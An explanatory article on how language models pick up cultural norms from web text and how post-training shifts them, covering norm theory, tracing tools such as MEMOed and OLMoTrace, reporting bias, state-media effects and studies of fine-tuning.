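# Cultural norms in language models: how they are learned from web text and measured against human writing

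## Cultural norms, written records and language models

Cultural norms are the standards that members of a group share about what is usual or acceptable, from how close to stand to a stranger to who pays for dinner. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web. That text shows signs of the norms its writers lived by. Researchers want to know whether models learn these norms along with grammar and facts and, if so, whether people could learn something about the writers from a model's output.

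Whether a biography mentions the subject's husband or wife is a small case that shows most of the difficulties. The actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers eloped in 1930. Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, found the elopement under "Career" in Young's Wikipedia article and under "Personal Life" in Withers's.

The pair fits a wider tendency for biographies to mention marriage and divorce more often for women than for men. Sun and Peng used a program to pick out event words in the biographies of celebrities in eight occupations, then ranked the events by how strongly they were associated with one sex. In the career sections of writers, actors, comedians, podcasters and dancers, a wedding or marriage was among the five events most associated with women, but this was not so for artists, chefs and musicians. Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer (2015), in *First Women,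 Second Sex*, looked at the infobox, the panel of key facts beside an article. In the English Wikipedia of 2014, 6.86% of women's biographies had a "spouse" entry there, against 1.56% of men's. Several other differences had a simple explanation (men's panels list teams because so many of the men are athletes), but the only explanation they found for this one was a tendency to include the entry for women. Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015) found in *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* that an English article that mentions its subject's divorce is 4.4 times more likely to be about a woman than about a man. The figures for five other language editions lie between 4.2 and 4.8.

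### What makes something a norm

Whether this pattern is a norm depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which usually show up as common behaviour and which social pressure maintains. This definition covers two things that Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argued for keeping separate: descriptive norms, which are what people in a group usually do, and injunctive norms, which are what they approve or disapprove of. The two coincide often enough that people confuse them.

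Most people disapprove of littering, but many do it anyway. In one experiment, Cialdini and colleagues either cleaned the floor of a hospital parking garage or covered it with handbills, sweet wrappers and paper cups. They then tucked a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car and watched 139 drivers return. In the littered garage, 41% dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. When an accomplice first drew the drivers' attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of them, the gap widened to 54% versus 6%. The researchers had changed only the evidence of what people do in that garage and how much drivers noticed it, not the general disapproval of littering.

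Wikipedia biographies show a similar split. Editors mention marriage more often when the subject is a woman, and some editors object to this. *Writing about women* (SarahSV, 2020), an essay to which more than fifty other editors contributed, advises against defining a notable woman by her relationships, especially in the title or first sentence, and cites the divorce figures as part of the problem. The essay is not site policy and carries a notice that it may lack broad support, so it is strong evidence of what some editors want but weaker evidence of what the community approves.

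In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri (2006) defines social norms partly by people's expectations of one another, so a widely shared desire is not enough to make a norm. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it only if they hold two beliefs. The first is that enough others follow the rule, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. The second is that enough others expect them to follow it, which is a normative expectation. For some people, the normative expectation matters only if a reward or punishment might follow.

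On Bicchieri's account, norms are therefore hard to infer from behaviour. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of their neighbours, so the habit is not a social norm. A norm can also exist where behaviour shows little sign of it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that the Ik, a people close to starvation, mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would later have to repay. A visitor would have seen little give and take among them, yet a norm of reciprocity explains why they worked at night. Prohibitions are even harder to infer, because when people obey one there is no act to observe, and an act can be absent for many reasons.

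People also misjudge each other's views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A personal normative belief is what someone thinks is right, and an expectation is what they think others believe is right. Behaviour often depends on the expectation rather than the personal belief, so a poll of private opinion can miss the norm entirely.

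The counts of spouse entries show a descriptive norm, meaning what editors usually do, but they do not show that any editor expects another to include the husband. The imbalance may be a habit that hardly anyone noticed until researchers counted, rather than a rule.

Sanctions, the rewards and punishments with which a group responds to a member's conduct, would help to settle the matter if one could see them. Bicchieri's examples of punishment range from gossip to ostracism. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that sanctions often carry little information about which rule somebody broke. People fall silent or keep their distance, and online communities frequently remove a contribution without explaining why. Wikipedia's editors once rejected "Sarah Brown (wife of Gordon Brown)" as an article title. SarahSV's essay records that decision, but the finished article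 shows no trace of the objection.

Norms differ from both values and facts about a culture. Values are broader. Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, describe them as the deeper ideals that guide a community in making and enforcing its norms. An editor can value equality of the sexes and still follow the habit about husbands. A model can be right or wrong about a cultural fact, such as California passing a no-fault divorce law in 1969, but people don't enforce such a fact through disapproval. Researchers don't always separate these concepts strictly. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, define norms and values separately but then say that they largely ignore the distinction, so the word "norms" or "values" in a study's title is a poor guide to what the study measured.

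### How a model comes by a norm

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes their training as two steps, and other developers follow the same broad plan. In the first step, pretraining, software splits a very large collection of text into tokens, short chunks that are often only a few characters long, and the model learns to predict which token comes next. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to raise the probability it would give the token that actually came next.

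Suppose a passage begins "She made her first film in 1928 and". If women's biographies in the collection mention a marriage at such points more often than men's do, a model that predicts well must give a husband a higher probability after "she" than a wife after "he". The model learns this difference from the text, without a programmer writing it as a rule. In a post on its *persona selection model*, Anthropic says that AI assistants differ from normal software because developers "grow" them from data rather than program them.

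A norm is implicit in a model when nobody labelled it as a norm and the model learned it because it helped to predict text. "Implicit" can also describe a norm that a community's members never wrote down, and a norm can be implicit in one sense but not the other. A model can learn an unwritten habit from thousands of biographies, and it can also learn the written advice against that habit, since Wikipedia's essays are on the web too.

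The collection also makes it harder to tell whose norms it reflects. Many different people wrote it, but models train on what Liu and colleagues call "a single stream of unattributed text". Because the text is not sorted by community, a model has to infer who is writing from the many clues in wording, language and subject.

A base model is a model that has been through pretraining only. It continues documents and has not been trained to follow instructions. Post-training covers the later stages, which turn it into an assistant. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) studied OLMo 3, a family of models whose developer released a copy after every stage. The developer first trained the base model on about 2.1 million examples of an instruction with a suitable response. It then trained the model on pairs of answers, one preferred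 to the other, and finally rewarded it on tasks where a program can check the result. The researchers could instruct the later versions to write a story about a person in a given job, but they had to give the base model the opening of such a story and let it continue.

During post-training, developers can change how a model uses the norms it learned from web text, deliberately or by accident. Findings about an assistant therefore reflect both web text and post-training, and separating their effects requires at least a comparison with the base model.

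### Practice, record, generated text and answer

Four things are easy to run together here:

1. Community practice is what the members of a group do and enforce, whether or not anyone has written it down.
2. The written record is what the group's texts contain, such as the infobox entries on Wikipedia.
3. Generated text is what a model tends to write when its task is something else, for instance whether a husband turns up when it writes the life of an invented actress.
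4. A stated answer is what a model replies when someone asks it outright whether a biography should mention the husband.

Two articles classified the elopement of Young and Withers differently, which shows how far written records can differ from practice. More generally, writers leave out what their readers take for granted, and much enforcement of norms happens without words. Some records show approval as well as behaviour. On the discussion site Reddit, for example, readers vote comments up or down, and Park and colleagues use the balance of votes to measure what each community prefers.

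How much a written record can show also depends on whose practice is being studied. Wikipedia biographies are direct evidence of how Wikipedia's editors write biographies, although they leave out the arguments and deletions behind the text. The same articles are only reports about marriage in Hollywood in 1930, written mostly by people who were not there.

Generated text can differ from both the written record and the real world. Gadhia and colleagues asked the OLMo 3 models to write life stories for people in 15 occupations, without specifying the person's sex, and compared the results with United States labour statistics for 2025. Except in the most heavily male occupations, the models made the worker a woman more often than the statistics would warrant, so their stories are not a reliable guide to the share of women in each occupation. The instruction examples used in post-training do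 not easily explain this, because they mention most of the 15 occupations mainly in connection with men. However, those examples are a small part of the models' training text, so the pattern could still come from elsewhere in it.

A model's answers about a norm may not match the other text it generates, just as people's stated opinions differ from their conduct. If a model has learned both the habit of mentioning husbands in women's biographies and the advice against it, the biographies it generates could well mention husbands even while its answers to direct questions repeat the advice.

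Research on this subject asks whether patterns in what people wrote reappear in what a model writes, and whether generated text, or a model's stated answer, can be evidence of community practice. To study the first question, researchers compare the model's writing with a reference corpus, a body of human-written text. For biographies the obvious choice is Wikipedia, despite its defects as a record. But a close match with Wikipedia does not settle the second question. A model that reproduced the gap in spouse entries exactly would reflect something real about how Wikipedians write, but its output would not show how many of the men had wives. To learn that, a researcher needs independent evidence, such as marriage registers, for at least enough cases to judge how far to trust the model in the rest.

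## How norms in web text reach a model during pretraining

Each time a model predicts a token during pretraining, it receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 openings of actresses' biographies that the model cannot distinguish, and 120 of them continue with the word "married". If the penalty depends only on whether the next word is "married", a model that always gives it a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). At 0.01 the average is 0.81 bits, because the penalty is large in the 120 cases where "married" does come next. The lowest possible average is 0.53 bits, which the model reaches only by giving "married" a probability of 0.12, its frequency in the text.

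This calculation uses only the text, so the model learns how often biographers mention a marriage, which may differ from how often their subjects married.

Biographies rarely open with exactly the same words, so a model cannot learn their openings by counting each one separately. It uses the same parameters for many similar passages, so what it learns from one actress's biography changes its predictions for the next. A pattern that appears across thousands of documents can therefore become a general association between a group and a behaviour.

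Researchers could measure such associations before large language models existed. A word embedding is a list of numbers for a word, computed so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) used embeddings computed from web text to measure how much more similar first names were, on average, to career words than to family words. The difference was greater for men's names than for women's. These embeddings give a word the same list in every sentence. A language model computes new numbers for each word in each passage, so it can associate a behaviour with a combination of details, such as a Japanese neighbour at dinner.

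*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moral text separates from text about ordinary social norms in a model's internal representations, along a different direction for each of five themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These directions were already present in the base model, and post-training only altered them. Predicting web text is therefore enough for a model to distinguish kinds of moral language, but this does not show that the model knows what a particular community condemns.

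### From a dish back to the documents

To connect an association with particular documents, researchers need a model whose training text is public. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used OLMo-7B, an early OLMo model, and its training corpus, Dolma. They call their method MEMOed, short for "memorization from pretraining document".

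Researchers had the model continue the opening "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat". They did the same for 109 other cultures. They also used versions with "she" or "my neighbor" in place of "he", and a second opening about what the neighbour is wearing. This produced 300 continuations for each culture and topic. Another model extracted the foods and clothing they mentioned, 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different items of clothing in all. For each pairing, such as miso soup with Japan, the researchers checked whether the training text linked the two closely enough for the model to have memorised the association.

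MEMOed first decides which documents count as evidence for a pairing. It uses three measurements:

- The token distance is the smallest number of tokens between any mention of the culture and any mention of the item.
- The sentence distance is the smallest number of sentences between them.
- The document signal-to-noise ratio is log₂ (mentions of the culture ÷ mentions of all other cultures). A tiny constant added to the lower number prevents division by zero.

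If a document's ratio is 0 or more, the culture appears in it at least as often as all the others combined. Such a document counts if the token distance is at most 2,048, the longest stretch of text that OLMo-7B takes in at once, so the culture and the item can appear in the same input. A document with a ratio of at least −1 but below 0 counts only if the sentence distance is at most two. Li and colleagues added this stricter rule because such documents often contain a relevant passage even when the rest is about something else.

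Suppose a web page about miso soup mentions Japan six times and other countries twice. Its ratio is log₂(6/2) = 1.58, so it passes if the soup is mentioned within 2,048 tokens of a mention of Japan. A page with three mentions of Japan and five of other countries has a ratio of log₂(3/5) = −0.74, so it must meet the local rule. A long article on the soups of the world might pass this way because of one paragraph about Japan. With two mentions of Japan and five of other countries, the ratio is −1.32, and the page does not count even if "Japan" and "miso soup" appear next to each other.

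MEMOed then calculates a contribution score for each culture for which the model generated the item. The score is the number of documents that count for the pairing divided by the number of all documents that contain the item. If 1,000 documents mention miso soup and 400 of them count for Japan, Japan's score is 0.4. MEMOed rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 and turns each into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average. If a culture's z-score is 2.6 or more, the item counts as memorised for that culture. Z-scores are unstable for items that the model generated for five cultures or fewer, so MEMOed counts these as memorised for the culture with the highest contribution score, provided that the score is above 1/110.

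The threshold favours items that belong to only one culture. Suppose the model generated a garment for twelve cultures. If all the evidence points to one culture, its z-score is above 3 and the garment counts as memorised for that culture. If the evidence divides equally between two, each has a z-score below 2.3 and the garment counts as memorised for neither. With six or seven cultures, no z-score can reach 2.6, however lopsided the evidence. Lowering the threshold to 2 changed the overall correlations very little, but the bias against shared items still matters for individual items. For example, MEMOed ties the hijab to Iran and treats its appearance in text about Saudi Arabians as borrowed.

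Li and colleagues sorted the pairings into four kinds. The kinds' shares change greatly when each item is weighted by how much of the model's output it fills rather than counted once.

| Kind of association | Example | Share of different items (food / clothing) | Share of output (food / clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Miso soup for Japan | 46% / 26% | 4% / 0.8% |
| Diffuse | Jeans or chicken for most cultures | 4% / 11% | 79% / 91% |
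| Cross-culture | Kimono for South Korea | Items memorised for another culture | 11% / 4% |
| Weak, traced to a memorised item | "Robe", a looser term for a kimono | 31% / 32% | 5% / 3% |

Diffuse items, which the model generated for at least half of the 110 cultures, are extremely common words. Almost all the diffuse clothing items appear at least 1,000 times as often in the training text as the memorised ones, and the model tended to generate them for more cultures when this gap was larger.

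The model mostly associates items from cultures with many pretraining documents with cultures that have few. For example, it described South Koreans wearing kimonos, and the documents that mention Japan, South Korea and kimonos together tend to be about Asian culture, fashion and art.

To trace weak associations, Li and colleagues had an instruction-trained version of OLMo define each memorised item, then matched the wording of the definitions to the remaining items. This linked the Vietnamese *ao dai* to "gown", for instance. About a third of all the clothing items were instead built from diffuse items, such as "blue shirt".

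The headline figures of 46% and 26% are thus the shares of different items that the researchers could trace, and most of what the model wrote was generic. Memorisation also varied widely between cultures. Memorised dishes made up about 42% of the food output for Mexico and none for Trinidad. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised items.

Dishes and garments are not norms. A document that links the kimono to Japan may not include who wears one, on what occasions, or what people think of a guest who comes without it. Li and colleagues asked 257 people born in eight of the countries which items originated in their culture or were emblematic of it. The answers mostly agreed with MEMOed, especially for clothing, but MEMOed also linked the business suit to Japan and the western-style bridal gown to India, which participants did not regard as typical. Of the results, links like these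 come closest to descriptive norms. People there do wear these clothes, and the training text contains enough about it for the link to stand out, though few people would list them if asked about their national dress.

OLMo-7B is also small and old by 2026 standards. Li and colleagues repeated two of their main analyses on a later version, trained on partly different text, and found similar correlations, but both versions belong to the same model family.

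Cultures mentioned in more documents tend to have more memorised items (the rank correlation is 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing). This is consistent with the documents producing the associations, but does not prove that they did. Much-discussed cultures differ from others in many ways, and Li and colleagues did not retrain the model without the relevant documents, such as the pages on miso soup.

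### Matching phrases in moral reasoning

Researchers have also tried to trace verdicts on conduct, which are closer to norms than dishes are. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the parts of a model's response that occur word for word in the training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a later and larger OLMo model, the data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes seconds because the developers sorted every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. One lookup then finds the longest match from any starting point in the response.

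OLMoTrace multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each matching span. It keeps the spans with the smallest products, which are the long ones and those with uncommon words, up to a limit of 5% of the number of tokens in the response. For a response of 458 tokens, the average in the developers' speed test, it would keep at most 23 spans. It then fetches up to ten documents for each span and ranks them by how well their words fit the prompt and the response.

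Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, used the tool on OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral dilemmas. The model had to reason step by step and then decide whether an action was permissible. They report that about 3.1% of the tokens in 26,382 English responses overlapped with the retrieved training text. The overlap was the same whether or not the model's decision agreed with the human label. About 86% of the overlap was in the step-by-step reasoning, and only about 1% was in the decision. They conclude that the model abstracts from many kinds of text instead of repeating memorised judgments.

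Farid and colleagues may well be right, but the tracing only weakly supports their conclusion. They kept OLMoTrace's 5% limit, which discards any further matches before the overlap is measured, and this partly explains the low figure. The share in the decisions is tiny because each decision is a word or a digit, while OLMoTrace searches for long, rare spans. They also found that responses in other languages mostly matched documents in the same language (89% for Chinese, 85% for Spanish). This result was almost inevitable, since exact matching cannot link an argument written in Chinese to the same argument in English.

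Even a good match does not show where a model learned a judgment. The phrase "the greatest good for the greatest number" appears in attacks on utilitarianism as well as in defences of it. The pages that matched the English responses most often included a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management, an online debate about utilitarianism and its rivals, and a pastor's blog. A model could use the same phrases as these pages without having learned its verdicts from any of them. OLMoTrace can also miss the real source. A model could learn from ten thousand complaints that people condemn queue-jumping, and OLMoTrace would find none of them if they shared no unusual phrase with the model's answer.

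Both papers warn against treating the matches as causes. Some techniques estimate how much a single training document influenced a response, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues say they need too much computation for trillions of tokens.

### What writers leave out

MEMOed and OLMoTrace both start from written text, which leaves out most of what people do. Writers tend to mention the remarkable and omit what everyone takes for granted, a tendency called reporting bias. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) pointed out that "murdered" appears far more often in text than "exhaled", even though exhaling is far more common than murder.

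A hypothetical example shows how badly this can mislead a model. Suppose that guests in some town take their shoes off at the door on 990 of every 1,000 visits. Writers mention this behavior one time in 200, but when a guest keeps their shoes on, they mention it half the time. For every 1,000 visits, the text will contain about five mentions of each. A model that learned this text perfectly would estimate a 50% chance that a guest keeps their shoes on, when the true figure is 1%.

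The more completely a community follows a descriptive norm, the less its own writing may show it. Injunctive norms should be easier to learn from text. A complaint about a guest who walked across the carpet in his boots is good evidence that people mind, but poor evidence of how often guests do it. Web text should therefore teach a model what people condemn more reliably than how often they do it. Models are more accurate on behaviour that people see as vulgar, which fits this expectation.

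Norms that nobody breaks or needs to defend should be the hardest to learn. People do explain them to outsiders, in etiquette books, travel guides and replies to new arrivals, so a model may know such a norm mainly from these explanations. Passing details also help. A novelist who has a character hunt for her shoes on the way out of a house unintentionally records the custom of taking shoes off indoors. The tracing studies do not show how much a model can infer from such details.

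Reporting bias also affects MEMOed. It counts a document only if the document names the culture, and someone in Osaka writing about last night's dinner has little reason to use the word "Japanese". Pages that name the culture are probably aimed at foreigners more often than the average page about Japanese food. The associations MEMOed finds may therefore reflect what people say about a culture more than what its members say among themselves.

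Many people's conduct is recorded only by others, if at all. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models can answer as a writer from a given period would, cautions that the written record holds only a biased sample of past behaviour. For example, in *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) drew 97.7% of the training text for their model of the years 1700 to 1913 from a collection of digitised books from Harvard Library. Only 0.07% came from the Proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where ordinary people's speech had some chance of being written down.

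Governments also create gaps in web text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European model, explains that its developers filtered Russian-language web text with special care because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's. Since 2023, for example, the law has in effect made it a crime to disagree publicly with the official position on LGBT rights. The threat of prosecution therefore creates the appearance of a shared norm in the text a model trains on. In some languages, the state also produces a large share of the text. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media account for up to 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

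### Training models on different communities' text

The direct way to find out how a community's text affects a model is to train copies of one model on different communities' text, keep everything else the same and compare the results. CommunityLM, a 2022 project, is an early example. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) describes how the CommunityLM researchers used the accounts that about a million American Twitter users followed to study two partisan communities. They fine-tuned one model for Democrats and another for Republicans, which means they trained each further on a smaller set of text, and compared what the two generated about 16 public figures. Each model rated the other side's politicians poorly, and the Republican model was more negative overall. The experiment shows that a community's likes and dislikes can pass into a model through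 ordinary posts, although attitudes to politicians are not norms.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment on Llama 2 13B, whose original training text contained relatively little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, state-controlled news that it had not scripted on the same topics and from the same dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then gave every version the same English post-training and compared its answers to 144 prompts about China with those of the original model.

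After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made its answers more favourable, so some of the effect may come from further training on any Chinese text. The difference between the first two sets, which covered similar events, measures the effect of the scripting itself. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 documents of random web text said that it was, while the one trained on the same number of scripted news articles said that China was a democracy. The change was largest for prompts in Chinese, and it carried over most strongly to languages that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

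This is direct evidence that pretraining text can change a model's evaluations without labels or instructions. The evidence concerns a government's standing rather than everyday conduct, and the scripted articles came at the end of training, where they may have had more influence than if mixed in from the start. Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely their procedure resembles the training of commercial models, but the data developers use certainly includes such text. In an open collection of web text, they found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with state-scripted or state-selected news, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of those documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking such sites would leave most of them in the data.

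Other researchers have trained models from scratch on historical text, so that the community they learn from is a past society. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase for "the Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller of two models continued with an antisemitic stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger wrote what looked like a demographic analysis, with invented and contradictory numbers. Given a neutral opening for a Warsaw news item, the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These are single samples, but they show that a model can learn a prejudice that appears only when the prompt raises the subject.

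Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on English text from before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and OpenAI's gpt-5.5 judge morally contested situations as good, bad or neither, and asked 240 people to predict the verdicts of one model or the other. Predicting talkie's verdicts weakened people's tendency to see the past as more moral than the present, compared with predicting gpt-5.5's. This result describes the participants' views rather than the norms of 1930, and Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the time believed. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the old text, because gpt-5.5 differs from talkie in size and post-training.

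In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain that they trained talkie to converse partly on etiquette manuals, so some of its period's norms reached it as explicit rules. The conversational version also has modern influences. They used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rate its answers. Some later text had also slipped into its pretraining data, and it can give a few facts about the Second World War.

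The base models allow a better comparison. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on recent web text, and released it as *talkie-web-13b-base* so that others could make controlled comparisons. They tested the pair on knowledge, language understanding and arithmetic. To compare norms, a researcher could give both models the same openings of stories or biographies and count what each writes next. Any difference would come from the training text, but not necessarily from its date, because talkie was trained on books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions, and people write differently in those than on the web.

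## How post-training changes the norms a model shows

Most people use assistants rather than base models such as talkie's modern twin, so the answers they read depend on post-training as well as web text.

Even one-word answers differ from what a plain summary of the web would contain. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of about a hundred categories, such as trees and tools. When asked for a vegetable, the models answered "carrot" 92% of the time, although "potato" is more common in text. Across categories, the most popular answer had an average share of 63%, compared with the 12% expected if models had given each answer in proportion to its frequency in text. Word frequency is a crude benchmark, because people write about potatoes for many reasons besides giving an example of a vegetable, but the gap is large.

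### Examples, preferences and rewards

The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example responses. The penalty works as in pretraining but applies only to the response. The model therefore picks up the habits of whoever wrote the responses, often another model.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, while Alpaca contains machine-generated tasks and responses. The researchers asked the models 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first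 tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and of a supportive one by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality learned from WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, it isn't evidence of the balance of opinion on the web.

The next stage, on pairs of answers that raters have compared, is called preference optimisation. In one common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the penalty for each pair is

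−log σ(β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here *a* is the preferred answer and *b* the rejected one, π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The penalty falls when training raises the probability of *a* by a larger factor than the probability of *b*. An older method, PPO, first trains a separate model to predict raters' choices and then uses that model's scores as rewards.

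In preference optimisation, the model learns from the differences between answers. If both answers in a pair mention an actress's husband and the rater prefers the better written one, the pair does little to change how often the model mentions husbands. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard collections took almost the same mix of stances. They conclude that preference optimisation rarely changes the stances that fine-tuning established, which is a little strong, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. When they built pairs whose answers took different stances, preference optimisation could change the model's stances.

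Post-training can also exaggerate a majority. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on American opinion-poll questions that divide two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied, from 0 to 100%, the share of examples that gave one group's majority answer. On the questions covered in training, the models chose the more common side more often than the examples did. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, for instance, a model would side with Democrats more than 70% of the time.

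Counting only a model's most likely answer makes some exaggeration unavoidable, because an option with a probability of 0.7 is then recorded as the answer every time. But the exaggeration remained when the researchers used the full probabilities. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training examples, the models shifted in the same direction, but less.

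Post-training can make an assistant's outputs unreliable for estimating frequencies in text. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, but after post-training its probabilities may not match the frequencies in any collection of text, even if the direction of the tendency is right.

### Testing a model before and after

Researchers separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same prompts. If the developer has released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each training stage, researchers can repeat the test on each one, as they can with OLMo 3. A norm that the base model already shows probably came from pretraining, while one that first appears after fine-tuning probably came from the fine-tuning examples.

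Base models are hard to compare with post-trained models because a base model may continue a question instead of answering it. Researchers rewrite the question as an unfinished text or put a few solved examples before it, but then the two models get different prompts. For this reason, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses base models only as a reference and draws its conclusions from the later training stages. Researchers can also give both models the base model's prompt, or compare the probabilities each model assigns to a fixed list of answers, without generating any text.

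### Why so many answers are about Japan

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) used this comparison to study which cultures models choose to write about. The researchers asked eight models 1,320 questions in 24 languages, covering 66 subjects, including etiquette, gender roles and law. The questions name no country, and the prompt told the model to choose the place itself. GPT-4o mini then listed up to five places that each answer referred to.

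On average, 66% of the answers referred to a country where the language of the question is official. The share was lowest in English, at 31%, and highest in Assamese, at 83%. Outside these countries, Japan was mentioned most, with an average of 577 mentions per language out of 10,560 answers, followed by the United States with 414. In English, Japan had 2,893 mentions and the United States 2,028.

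The paper's title overstates how general this is. Japan had more mentions than the United States in eleven of the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, and fewer in the rest. Japan's lead was largest in Russian and Chinese, while the United States led in languages including Korean, Bengali and Hausa.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight other models before and after post-training, in English only. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight, from an average of 148 to 341. Mentions of the United States rose in four models and fell in the other four, including all three Qwen models from China, though the average across all eight rose from 299 to 343.

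The base models also left an average of 243 questions unanswered, compared with 13 for the post-trained models. Some of these were answers the researchers discarded because they merely repeated a country from the solved examples. After post-training, average mentions of Japan per 100 answered questions rose from 14 to 26, while those of the United States fell slightly, from 28 to 26. The apparent growth in mentions of the United States came from the models answering more questions.

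The post-trained models named more distinct places (149 on average, up from 116) but divided their mentions less evenly. The researchers measured evenness with normalised entropy, which is 1 when every place gets the same number of mentions and 0 when one place gets them all. It fell in seven of the eight models, and the average fell from 0.73 to 0.65.

The OLMo checkpoints show when the change happened. These are the mentions per 100 answered questions in the base model, after supervised fine-tuning and in the final version:

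| Model | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 → 12 → 13 | 8 → 49 → 45 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5 → 28 → 17 | 19 → 30 → 29 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 5 → 32 → 37 | 26 → 17 → 13 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 5 → 37 → 34 | 26 → 17 → 26 |

In every model, most of Japan's rise came with supervised fine-tuning. The United States gained at that stage in OLMo 2 but lost in OLMo 3, so fine-tuning does not push every model towards the same country. The change of prompt does not seem to explain the results, because the preference for Japan and the United States largely remained when the researchers gave three of the final OLMo models the base models' prompt.

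Pretraining still matters, as models named a wider range of countries in languages with more web text (rank correlation 0.84). The preference also depends on the question. When Parikh asked models simply to name a country, they named the United States in only two of 820 answers and spread the rest across countries such as Japan, France and Canada. In an older survey of American students, 66% named the United States first.

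Fernandez de Landa and colleagues counted the places mentioned in the answers but did not check what the models said about them. The choice of place still affects which norms people see. Someone who asks an assistant how a guest should behave, without naming a country, has a fair chance of reading about Japanese etiquette. A researcher who collected such answers to learn what web text says about guests would overestimate how much of it concerns Japan.

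### Did fine-tuning create the preference or reveal it?

A preference that first shows after fine-tuning may still have been in the base model. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) discusses this problem for a broader pattern, the tendency of different models to give similar answers to open-ended prompts. The similarity was already strong after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards. Fine-tuning could have caused the similarity, or it could have taught the models to answer in a way that brought out patterns from pretraining.

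Parikh's results mostly support the second explanation. For each category, he took about six of the 105 models' most common answers and measured the probability that several base models gave to each. The base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning, but the share of its answers that were the favourite rose from 23% to 54%, partly because the model learned to answer at all.

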